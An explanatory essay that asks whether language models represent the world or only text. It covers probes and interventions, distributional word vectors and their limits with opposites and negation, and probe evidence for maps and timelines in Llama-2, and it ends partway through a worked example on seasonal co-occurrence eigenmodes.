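# Do Language Models Represent the World or Only Text?

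## What the question asks and the machinery it concerns

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. To answer a question, the network does arithmetic on vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and whatever it has learned about Paris, for example, has to be somewhere in that arithmetic. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what the vectors represent. They might represent things in the world, such as the city of Paris and its location; only patterns in text, such as which words tend to appear near "Paris"; or what people say and believe about Paris, which is usually but not always true.

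### One sentence on its way through a model

Suppose a model has received the words "Paris is in" from the sentence "Paris is in France". The program first splits the text into tokens, the units of its fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. The model stores a vector for each token, called its embedding, which is typically several thousand numbers long. At this stage "Paris" gets the same embedding whether the text is about the French capital or the town in Texas.

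The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position in the text, and the vector at one layer and one position is called an activation. Layers bring in context through an operation called attention, which mixes information from earlier positions into each position and gives more weight to the relevant ones. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention connects "it" with "class". The model predicts the token after "Paris is in" from the last layer's activation at "in", so that activation must hold whatever the model needs to choose the token.

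Call this last activation *h*. For every token *k* in the vocabulary the model also has a learned vector *u_k*. It multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the products, which gives a score, *z_k* = *u_k* · *h*, and it then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(*k* | "Paris is in") = exp(*z_k*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j*)

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, "France", "the" and "Italy", scores of 5, 3 and 1 would give probabilities of about 87, 12 and 1.6 percent. These are probabilities of tokens, so the 12 percent on "the" is not evidence of doubt about where Paris is. The sentence may continue with "the north of France". To write more than one token, the program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

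Training sets all the numbers the network uses to do this (its weights), and it has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model receives text from websites, books and computer code, often trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to lower a penalty, −log P(the token that came next). In the invented example, the penalty is 0.14 if the text continues with "France" and 4.1 if it continues with "Italy". The penalty depends only on the text, so a body of text that always put Paris in Italy would train the model toward "Italy" just as readily. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

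Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Engineers train it on examples of good responses, and then on rewards. Some rewards come from people who rank the model's answers. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) point out in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that others come from objective rules. A rule can check whether an answer is correct, so at this stage the training signal can depend on something other than what a text contained.

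The leading models of 2026 learn from more than text. *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026) describes a model whose developers combined images with language throughout pretraining and then trained it by reinforcement (trial, error and reward) on over 30 categories of task. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) mentions training environments in which the model operates a computer. But the question of what the vectors represent is sharpest for models trained only on text. A camera gives a system some contact with streets and rivers, so a skeptic has to argue that the contact is of the wrong kind, whereas a skeptic about a text-only model can ask where any contact would have come from.

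### Reading an activation and changing it

An activation is a few thousand numbers without labels. To find out what information they carry, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum: score = *w* · *a* + *b*, where *a* is the activation. Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to labeled examples.

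Suppose the property is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In "The keys to the cabinet …" the subject is plural, so the right verb is "are", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A researcher collects many such beginnings, labels each one, records the activation just before the verb and fits *w* so that plural subjects get positive scores. If activations had only three entries, the probe might have weights (0.8, −0.5, 0.1) and *b* = 0. An activation of (2, −1, 3) would then score 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.4, so the probe would classify the subject as plural. If the probe also does well on sentences that were not used to fit it, the activations carry the information in a form that is easy to read.

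It does not follow that the model uses the information. A radiologist can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, and the hand has no use for the figure. So researchers also intervene: they change the activation on purpose and see whether the output changes as predicted. The simplest way of erasing what the probe reads is to subtract the part of the activation that lies along *w*:

*a*′ = *a* − ((*w* · *a*) / (*w* · *w*)) *w*

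This turns (2, −1, 3) into roughly (−0.13, 0.33, 2.73), which scores zero, so the probe can no longer distinguish singular from plural. If the model now starts writing "The keys to the cabinet is", it was relying on what the researcher removed. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment of this kind by Lasri and colleagues (2022), in which erasing information about grammatical number directly impaired the model's subject-verb agreement. A crude enough change will damage any network, so the inference holds only if the model's other abilities remain intact.

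Grammatical number is a property of sentences, so a clean result about it shows that a model represents something about language. It leaves open whether any of the model's activations represent actual keys or cabinets.

### Three questions under one word

Much of the dispute goes on under the word "understanding", which covers at least three questions:

- Do the words that a model produces mean anything? When a chatbot prints "Paris is in France", does its "Paris" refer to the city, or do only the readers supply the reference?
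- Do the model's activations represent anything outside text? The activation over "Paris" might be about a city, or only about how a word behaves.
- Do those activations track truth? Would they have been different if the fact had been different?

Whether a system's words have meaning, whether its internal states represent the world, and whether those representations are accurate are separate questions, and they can have different answers. A recorded announcement in a railway station means something, though no state inside the loudspeaker represents a train. Rats have maps of familiar mazes in their brains but have no words. An atlas from 1985 represents two German states, which was correct until they became one in 1990, and it went out of date without any change to its pages. So an argument that a chatbot's words have meaning does not show that its activations represent anything, and an activation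 that represents a city's location may represent it inaccurately.

Each question has its own literature. The literature on words centers on the grounding problem, which is how a system that has only processed symbols could connect them to things. Philosophers commonly hold that an activation represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses it for that information, and it can be wrong.

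Good performance alone cannot settle whether a model represents the world. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that stores every possible short conversation in a giant database and replies by looking up the matching string. It converses perfectly but has only the list to draw on. Unlike Blockhead, real language models write sentences that their training text did not contain, and Millière and Buckner note that their capacity for memorizing is limited. But milder versions of the problem are common. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions well when they resembled its training pictures. In those pictures, malignant lesions more often had a ruler beside them, and the network had learned to look for rulers. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa discusses a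 transformer he co-developed, the type of network behind today's language models. It gave correct directions around Manhattan 99 percent of the time but had no sound model of the city. Failure is weak evidence too, since a model can have the relevant ability and still fail because of how the task is worded.

Consciousness is no better as a test, because on the usual accounts representation doesn't require experience. The standard example is a state in a frog's brain that stands for a fly, and we can ask whether that state is accurate without knowing what being a frog is like. Some philosophers hold the same about words. Emma Borg, for example, argues that a model's outputs can have ordinary linguistic meaning, inherited from the community whose language it is, even though the model lacks conscious understanding. Consciousness also wouldn't ensure that a model tracks the truth, since a conscious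 being can be wrong about nearly everything. A minority disagrees that representation can occur without consciousness. The neuroscientist John Krakauer reserves "representation" for conscious, deliberate thought such as planning and imagining, which rules out language models before anyone runs an experiment. But that is a choice about how to use the word, and it leaves open the experimental question of what a model's activations carry and do.

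### How experts have divided

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds language software, in May and June 2022, half a year before the release of ChatGPT. Among 327 active researchers, excluding the few who took no side, 51 percent agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". The figure rose to 67 percent for a model that also had images or sensor data. Only 36 percent thought that text-only tests could measure understanding, so some respondents evidently believed that a model could gain understanding from text even though such tests couldn't measure it.

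The even split is slightly less reliable than it appears. Respondents in the United States agreed at almost twice the rate of those in Europe (61 against 31 percent), and they made up 58 percent of the sample, compared with 35 percent of the members of the field's main professional association. A different mix of countries might well have changed the total. Michael and colleagues also deliberately left "understand" undefined, so two people could expect exactly the same of future models and still give opposite answers.

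Researchers' views may have shifted by the winter of 2024–25. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked 303 researchers from several fields to tick the abilities that current systems lack, and only 36 percent ticked understanding. They read this as a change since 2022. The comparison is shaky, since the earlier question was about what some model could ever do, and leaving a box empty is not the same as saying that a system has the ability. For example, 47 percent did not tick "embodiment" as lacking, although ChatGPT has no body. When asked directly whether current systems are intelligent, about 29 percent said yes.

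Prominent researchers have been less hesitant. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who calls text "a projection of the world" and holds that a network that predicts text well learns a compressed model of that world. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, defend a similar claim for any sufficiently powerful learner, biological or artificial. Mitchell cites Yann LeCun, then at Meta, for the opposing view. He and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that no system trained on language alone will ever approach human intelligence, however long it is trained.

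### "It only predicts the next token"

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that language models are trained to predict tokens, so that is all they do, and it is a mistake to say they represent the world. If this argument were sound, the experiments would be unnecessary. Millière and Buckner object that it leaves out post-training, which optimizes the model for other things, and that the objective used to train a system does not fully describe the resulting system.

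*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) develops the point about post-training with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer started adapting it for play, with colors and molds. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but its makers never reworked the basic product for that purpose, so on this account it remains a water displacer that happens to lubricate. Language models resemble Play-Doh, because their makers go on to optimize them for answering questions and giving advice. The same reasoning explains why hardly anyone stops at the equally true description that a model only multiplies numbers, since training gave the arithmetic a function involving words.

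This argument does not apply to base models, which have had no post-training, and Hussain and colleagues concede that the great bulk of data and computing still goes into pretraining. For base models, the case rests on the error about objectives. Hussain and colleagues observe that evolution selected human beings for leaving descendants, and by the same logic people would be "just next-child producers". A simple objective can produce a complicated system if doing well requires complicated machinery. They acknowledge that the analogy is limited, because the environment in which humans evolved may have been much richer than a pile of text. The analogy shows that the inference from a simple objective to a simple system is invalid, but not that pretraining builds anything like a mind.

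Saying that a model "predicts the next token" also doesn't explain why it can do things that another model can't. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, but only the first can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s. A defender of the phrase can correctly reply that the models had different training texts, but that explanation still depends on what those texts changed in the network.

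Sutskever's argument takes a similar shortcut in the opposite direction. The world shaped the text, but a network trained on that text does not necessarily represent the world, since it might predict very well from regularities among words. The training objective is a reasonable place to start because it constrains what a model is likely to learn. But what a particular model did learn is a fact about its weights and activations, which researchers can investigate with probes and interventions.

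## What closeness between word vectors measures, and what speakers mean by meaning

Long before ChatGPT, programmers turned words into vectors by counting which words appear near each other in large bodies of text. These vectors are a good test of whether a vector can hold a word's meaning, because we know exactly what went into them. Words with close vectors often have similar meanings, as with "cat" and "dog" or "Paris" and "Rome". But closeness fails to match meaning in predictable ways because of how the counting works.

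### Words and their company

The method rests on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. Textbooks credit it to two linguists, Zellig Harris in the United States and J. R. Firth in Britain. In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) defined the distribution of a word or other element of language as the sum of its environments, meaning the arrangements of other elements in which it occurs. He expected that words further apart in meaning would often differ more in distribution. Firth supplied the slogan in a 1957 survey of linguistic theory: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" His example was "ass", which English speakers of his day used in phrases such as "you silly ass" and "don't be such an ass".

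Harris and Firth were both more cautious than the slogan suggests. Harris thought that the structure of a language and the structure of meaning resemble each other in some respects but are "not identical". For instance, people can have a feeling that their language gives them no ready way to express, and their store of meanings changes over the years while their language stays much the same. Firth held that a word's habitual neighbors indicate part of its meaning, as when "cows" goes with "milk" but "tigresses" does not. He also wanted linguists to place every text in a "context of situation", which included the people present, what they were doing and the objects around them, and a file of text contains none of that. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, argue that Harris and Firth held quite different theories of meaning, although researchers cite them together.

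### From counts to closeness

To turn the hypothesis into numbers, a programmer picks a window, perhaps five words on either side, and counts how often each pair of words falls within it. Raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are, since "the" turns up near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

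PMI(*i*, *j*) = log( *P_ij* / (*P_i* *P_j*) )

Here *P_ij* is the share of all counted pairs that consist of word *i* and word *j*, and *P_i* and *P_j* are the shares that involve each word. If the two words occurred independently, *P_ij* would equal *P_i* *P_j* and the PMI would be log 1, which is 0. A positive PMI means the words occur together more often than they would by chance.

Suppose a small collection of text yields these counts for three temperature words and four context words:

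| | water | weather | tap | steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| cold | 8 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| scalding | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The counts add up to 50. "Scalding" accounts for 10 of them and "steam" for 8, so the two would occur together 10 × 8 / 50 = 1.6 times by chance. They occur together 5 times, which gives a PMI of log(5 / 1.6), or about 1.14 with natural logarithms. "Cold" and "steam" never occur together, so their PMI is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. The usual fix is to set every negative value to zero, which gives positive PMI. *Why So Down?* (2019) observes that this works well in practice but seems unprincipled, because it is unclear what the discarded values contained.

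To compare two words, researchers most often use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It ignores their lengths, so a rare word can be close to a common one. For the rows "hot" and "cold", the products add up to 64 + 42 + 16 + 0 = 122, and the cosine is 122 / (11.18 × 11.36), or 0.96. For "hot" and "scalding", it is 51 / (11.18 × 6.48), or 0.70. So "hot" is closer to its opposite than to its near-synonym, the kind of exception Harris allowed for with "often". Positive PMI widens the gap, giving 0.98 for "cold" and 0 for "scalding", although the zero is partly due to the tiny table, in which "hot" occurs with "steam" slightly less often than chance would predict.

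These counts are invented, but real text shows the same pattern. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", where the opposites fill the same slot. Opposites usually differ in one respect and agree in nearly every other. "Hot" and "cold" are both everyday adjectives for the temperature of drinks, rooms and days, whereas "scalding" is rarer and describes fewer things.

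### How word2vec compresses the table

A real table is far too large to use as it stands. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, it has ten billion cells, most of them empty. Word2vec, a program that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013, gives each word a vector of a few hundred numbers without building the table. Its best-known version moves a window through the text and adjusts the vectors so that the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) is high for pairs of words that occur together and low for pairs picked at random.

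That procedure is a way of compressing the table of PMI values. *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) credits Levy and Goldberg with showing in 2014 that word2vec implicitly factorizes the table, meaning that it looks for vectors whose dot products reproduce the cells. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) notes that their proof assumed vectors with at least as many entries as the vocabulary has words, which would not compress the table at all, though later work relaxed the assumption.

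A more recent result covers the compressed case. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, who are mainly interested in the shapes that months and cities form, start from a normalized table:

*M_ij* = (*P_ij* − *P_i* *P_j*) / (½ (*P_ij* + *P_i* *P_j*))

This is close to PMI when two words occur together about as often as chance predicts, but it gives a pair that never occurs together −2 instead of negative infinity. Word2vec's vectors keep the table's largest eigenmodes. An eigenmode is a pattern across the whole vocabulary, such as one that is positive for words about weather and negative for words about finance. Keeping a few hundred of them preserves the broad patterns and discards fine detail, so two words can end up close without sharing many exact neighbors if their neighbors belong to the same broad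 patterns. Because the vectors are built only from co-occurrence, closeness between two of them measures how similar the words' surroundings are.

### Similar or merely related

Words can share surroundings because they mean nearly the same thing, like "car" and "automobile", or because they belong to the same topic, like "car" and "road", which both appear in reports of traffic accidents. In 2015, Felix Hill and colleagues published SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs that people rated for similarity in the strict sense. Pairs like "car" and "road" received low ratings. In another collection, MEN, people rated word pairs for relatedness instead.

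*One Word Is Not Enough* (Ranjan, 2025) compares how well different vectors reproduce the human rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no connection. Word2vec scores 0.74 on MEN but only 0.44 on SimLex. Other vectors of its generation show the same gap, as expected of vectors built from co-occurrence.

Newer models reach 0.69 on SimLex, but their scores depend heavily on how the word is presented. The model voyage-3 had a correlation of −0.07 with the human ratings when given bare words, and 0.59 when Ranjan wrote "Represent the semantic concept:" in front of each word. The model and the words were the same in both cases, so voyage-3 does not assign a single similarity to "car" and "automobile".

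### King, man, woman, queen

Word vectors became famous for analogies. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the nearest remaining word is often "queen". Many people took this as evidence that the vectors contained the concepts of royalty and gender.

The standard test does not allow any of the three input words as an answer. In *Issues in Evaluating Semantic Spaces Using Word Analogies* (2016), Tal Linzen showed that this can make the arithmetic look much better than it is. In an invented example with two-entry vectors, "king" is (5, 1), "queen" is (5, 2), "man" is (1, 1) and "woman" is (1, 1.4). King minus man plus woman gives (5, 1.4), which is closest to "king" itself. The test excludes "king", so "queen" wins, even though the step from "man" to "woman" is less than half the step from "king" to "queen". Here the test mostly detects that "queen" is a neighbor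 of "king". Linzen proposed checking whether simply picking a neighbor of the third input word, in this case "king", does as well as the arithmetic, and for some relations it does quite well.

Still, the parallel steps are sometimes real, and there is a good explanation for them. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) cites work by Korchinski and colleagues which assumes that a few separate attributes control which words occur together. Suppose being royal adds a fixed amount to a word's PMI with "throne", being male adds a fixed amount to its PMI with "he", and so on for every context. The row for "king" is then royal + male, and the row for "queen" is royal + female. Subtracting male from the row for "king" and adding female gives exactly the row for "queen". A successful analogy therefore reveals structure that anyone could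 already find in the text without knowing what a monarch is.

### What is wrong with the cosine itself

Part of the problem is the measure itself, the cosine between word vectors. Word2vec has two sets of vectors, one for words and one for contexts, and training depends only on the dot products between the two sets. If you multiply the first entry of every word vector by 10 and divide the first entry of every context vector by 10, those dot products stay the same, so the model makes the same predictions. But the cosines between word vectors change. For example, the word vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, with a cosine of 0. After the change they are (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98.

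Harald Steck and colleagues at Netflix made this argument for a related family of models in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024). They found that some training methods fix the scale of each vector entry, while others leave it free and so make the cosines arbitrary. Cosines are clearly not random in practice, since word2vec reaches 0.74 on MEN, but their values depend partly on choices that weren't made with meaning in mind.

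Cosine similarity also doesn't capture the direction of a relation. Diera and Scherp (2026) note in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* that every dog is an animal, but not every animal is a dog, while the cosine between the vectors for "dog" and "animal" is the same in either order.

### Four things a speaker might mean by meaning

Philosophers distinguish four things people may be asking about when they ask what a word or sentence means. Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. Sense, a term the German logician Gottlob Frege introduced in 1892, is the way a word presents that thing. The truth conditions of a sentence are the circumstances in which it would be true. Speaker meaning, which the philosopher Paul Grice analyzed in 1957, is what a person intends to convey by saying something, and it may be quite different from what the words standardly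 mean.

Frege's problem concerned two names for Venus. The Greeks called it Hesperus in the evening and Phosphorus in the morning, and at first they did not realize they were seeing one object. The names have the same reference. Yet "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, while "Hesperus is Phosphorus" was an astronomical discovery, so the names must differ in something else, which Frege called sense.

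Closeness is a poor test of shared reference. "Venus" and "Mars" appear among very similar words but refer to different planets. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both refer to Venus, but in ancient texts their surrounding words would differ, with many mentions of sunset around the first and of dawn around the second. That difference supports closeness as a measure of sense, since the two names differ in sense by their association with evening and morning. But surrounding words also reflect much that has nothing to do with sense. Modern writers mention Hesperus and Phosphorus together mostly when discussing Frege, which pulls the vectors toward each other, and "phosphorus" is also a chemical element, which pulls its vector toward those for "fertilizer" and "matches".

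Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, from 1975, poses a harder problem for the distributional view. Putnam imagined a planet exactly like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. People there also call it "water". In 1750, before anyone could tell the compounds apart, people on both planets would have written the same sentences about it. Putnam held that their words nevertheless referred to different liquids. Causal theories of reference, which he helped develop, explain this difference by the liquid each population had interacted with. If a programmer trained word2vec separately on each planet's libraries from 1750, with the same settings, the vectors would be identical, so the cosine between the two vectors for "water" would be 1. If Putnam is right, the two words would still refer to different liquids, and no amount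 of text from 1750 could determine what "water" referred to.

A vector can also fail to capture what a speaker means, because people use the same sentence to mean different things. One guest says "It's cold in here" to get a window closed, and another says it to compliment the host on a wine cellar. A model that receives only the sentence must give it the same vector in both cases. The two uses differ in what Firth called the context of situation. Some of that context can be written down, and a model that also receives the preceding conversation may well distinguish the request from the compliment, but it is then using much more than the words that usually appear near these four.

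### A sentence and its negation

The remaining part of meaning is truth conditions. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" cannot both be true, and speakers consider that about the largest difference in meaning two sentences can have. No cosine similarity value represents contradiction. A low score usually means that two sentences are about different things, but these two are about the same horse and the same color.

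Researchers have tested this on text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector so that a search program can find the passages closest to a query. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a near-equivalent, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with a negation of the original sentence. Eight of nine models scored the negation as closer to the original, and one scored the two equally. For example, gte-base gave the negation a similarity score of 0.94 and the near-equivalent 0.82.

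The models did better over a large set of sentence pairs. When people had rated two sentences as almost equivalent, the models on average put them closer together than a sentence and its negation 77 percent of the time. When people had rated them as roughly equivalent, the results were split evenly. So in these models, inserting "not" moves a sentence's vector about as far as changing a few of the sentence's details.

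A search program must rank the right passage first, which takes more than registering that two passages differ. The NevIR benchmark tests this with two passages that differ only in a negation, such as a locked and an unlocked box, and one query that fits each. A model gets credit only if it ranks the passages correctly for both queries. Guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time, and a model that ignored the negation would always fail because it would rank the passages the same way for both queries. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 22.6 percent for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 39 percent for GritLM-7B, the best embedding model tested. People score about 100 percent.

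Newer embedding models still have the problem. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite tens of thousands of documents so that each contradicted one claim in the original. They then measured how close each version was to a query on the topic. Qwen3-Embedding-8B placed the original closer in 56 percent of cases and a recent Jina model in 52 percent, and the two versions' closeness scores typically differed by 0.01. Both versions address the topic, so neither ranking is wrong, and the figures show only that the contradiction barely affects closeness. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) used tests that had a right answer. Models had to rank a statement consistent with a set of definitions above a very similar one that contradicted it. The best of more than 25 models got 57 percent of these hard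 cases right.

### Other readings of the same vectors

A defender of the distributional view can accept all these results and reply that they concern only one way of reading a vector. Cosine similarity reduces hundreds of numbers to one, combining every way in which two words differ. In the table of counts, "hot" and "cold" scored 0.96 across all four columns. The "steam" column alone puts the words in order of temperature, with 0 for "cold", 3 for "hot" and 5 for "scalding". The vectors contained this order, but the cosine obscured it by including the columns for water, weather and taps.

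Semantic projection is a general version of this trick. To get a size axis, a researcher subtracts the vector for "small" from the vector for "large", usually averaging over several such pairs, and then measures how far along that line each word falls:

size(*w*) = *w* · (*large* − *small*) / |*large* − *small*|

An axis from "safe" to "dangerous" works the same way. Dolphins and alligators are fairly close in size but differ greatly in danger, so a single measure of their similarity could not be right for both properties. Gabriel Grand and colleagues tested the method in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features from word embeddings* (2022), using vectors built only from word co-occurrence. For many combinations of category and property, though not all, the order of the words along the axis matched people's ratings.

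The same method works for opposites. Diera and Scherp gave Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, pairs of words in neutral sentences such as "The word happy relates to sad", and recorded its activations. Cosine similarity hardly distinguished opposites from synonyms, because almost all the words were close to one another. But a linear probe identified opposites with up to 98 percent accuracy on words it had not seen in training. Its accuracy on synonyms was lower, at 74 percent.

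It is unclear whether the model uses the distinction. When Diera and Scherp added the relevant features to activations for unrelated words, the probe usually reclassified the words as opposites. They did not test whether the model's output changed, and they claim only an effect on the probe.

There is similar evidence for negation. Cao improved results considerably without changing the embedding models, by giving more weight to the vector entries that best separated negations from paraphrases. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied models that place images and captions in one space, and found that adding "not" shifts a caption's vector in much the same direction whatever the caption is about. Using this shift to rank images gave the correct order about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, so the signal is real but weak. *NSFL* (2026) also leaves the embeddings unchanged.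 It compares a passage's score for a negated query with its score for the same query without the "not" and amplifies the difference, which raised performance on NevIR's paired measure by 19 to 25 percent. But the method must be told beforehand which query is negated, so it supplies some of the understanding that the test was meant to detect.

Further training can also make the cosine a better measure of meaning, at least on tests. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* reports that it raised one model's score on the paper's main test from 64 to 98 percent. But van den Elsen and colleagues found that an embedding model trained on one collection of negations did no better on a different collection and became worse at ordinary search. These results suggest that the model had learned patterns specific to a dataset rather than what "not" does.

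The defender also argues that fixed word vectors are a poor guide to language models. Word2vec has only one vector for "bank", whether the text is about rivers or loans, whereas a language model's activations depend on the context. Ranjan cites Kawin Ethayarajh's 2019 finding that fixed vectors explain less than 5 percent of the variation in the activations of BERT, an early transformer. A language model can also process a query and a passage together instead of comparing two finished vectors by their angle. Attention can then connect the "not" in one with the claim in the other.

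Reading the query and passages together makes a large difference on negation. In van den Elsen and colleagues' NevIR tests, OpenAI's o3-mini read them this way and scored 77 percent, while the best embedding model scored 39 percent. Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a variant in *Preference Is Not Position*. A search system that relied mainly on embeddings got 11 percent of the pairs right, and the figure rose to 59 percent when a mid-sized language model, Qwen3-14B, graded each top passage together with the query. Negation is still harder than affirmation for language models. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that a "not" in the prompt strongly affected the predictions of six base models, but that the models were right less often with it than without it.

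So the failures with opposites and negation are mostly failures of the cosine, and they are weak evidence about what a language model's activations contain. Twin Earth is a different problem, because any readout of two identical vectors gives identical results. The defender's best answer is that Putnam's argument applies to people as well. No examination of the brains of a man on Earth in 1750 and his double on Twin Earth would have shown that one was thinking about H₂O and the other about XYZ. If that doesn't stop human words from referring to water, then the lack of such a difference between vectors doesn't prove that a model's words refer to nothing, although the man on Earth, unlike the model, had drunk water.

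## Why maps and calendars appear in vectors learned from text

Semantic projection can extract the rough sizes of animals from word vectors, and similar methods can extract geographic information. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities using latent semantic analysis, a forerunner of word2vec. The subject became publicly disputed in 2023, when two MIT researchers reported a much more accurate map in the activations of a large language model.

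### The map in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied Meta's Llama-2 models, which were trained on two trillion tokens. They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and made separate lists for the United States and New York City. They also collected the names of historical figures with their years of death, the titles of songs, films and books with their release dates, and newspaper headlines with their publication dates. They ran each name, title or headline through the model, recorded the activation at its last token, and fitted a linear probe to predict the latitude and longitude or the date.

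The table gives each probe's R² on names not used to fit it. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average.

| | World | US | New York City | Historical figures | Songs, films, books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, linear probe | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
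| Llama-2 70B, linear probe | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Llama-2 70B, nonlinear probe | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

The larger model did better on every list. A nonlinear probe did almost no better than a linear one. Asking the model for the location before giving the name also made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

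Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could score well even if the model had no map. If the activations recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn from its training examples that "in France" means latitude 46 and "in Japan" means latitude 36, and the geography would be in the probe. To test for this, they fitted new probes with one country left out each time. They scored each prediction by the percentage of other places that the probe put closer to the place's true location than it put the place itself, so lower is better and chance is 50 percent. For the 70B model, the score was normally 7 percent and rose to 16 percent for places in the omitted country. The probes tended to put that country in the right direction but at the wrong distance, which Gurnee and Tegmark called weak evidence for a map.

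They also changed the values of single neurons (units inside a layer) to test whether the model uses this information. One neuron in Llama-2 7B has a value that rises and falls with release dates. They prompted the model with a title, its creator and the words "was written in 19", and found that fixing this neuron at different values changed the predicted decade for the song, the film and the book they tried. For the neurons that tracked location, they only set the value to zero and recorded where the model's predictions got worse, often in sentences about climate. Their evidence that the model uses the information was therefore better for time than for space. They concluded that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model", but conceded that a map is not yet a model of how anything in the world works.

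In *muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the data but rejected the conclusion. The probe had put dozens of North American cities in the Atlantic, and older, simpler techniques had already found geography in text. He wrote that you don't need a large language model to discover that Dallas and Austin appear in sentences about Texas.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) later tested how well fixed word vectors, which record only which words occur together, predict coordinates and years of death for the names in Gurnee and Tegmark's lists. Averaging the vectors for the words in each name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. Llama-2 7B scored 0.87 and 0.78 in the same tests, so the word vectors achieved more than half of the model's score.

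### Four seasons on a circle

Karkada and colleagues explain why vectors learned from text contain maps and calendars. They start from a regularity they call translation symmetry. Once you correct for how common each word is, how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year, so January and March occur together about as often as June and August.

The four seasons are enough to show what follows. Suppose the normalized co-occurrence (a close relative of pointwise mutual information) is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighboring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones:

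| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Word2vec keeps the largest eigenmodes of a table like this, which are the patterns that keep their shape when you multiply them by the table. Take the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), which is positive for winter and negative for summer. Multiplying by the winter row gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, the spring row gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, the summer row gives −0.9 and the autumn row gives 0. The pattern comes back 0.9 times as large, and 0.9 is called its eigenvalue. There are four eigenmodes in all:

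- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.9
- (1, 0, −1, 0), with eigenvalue 0.9
- (0, 1, 0, −1), with eigenvalue 0.9
- (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.3

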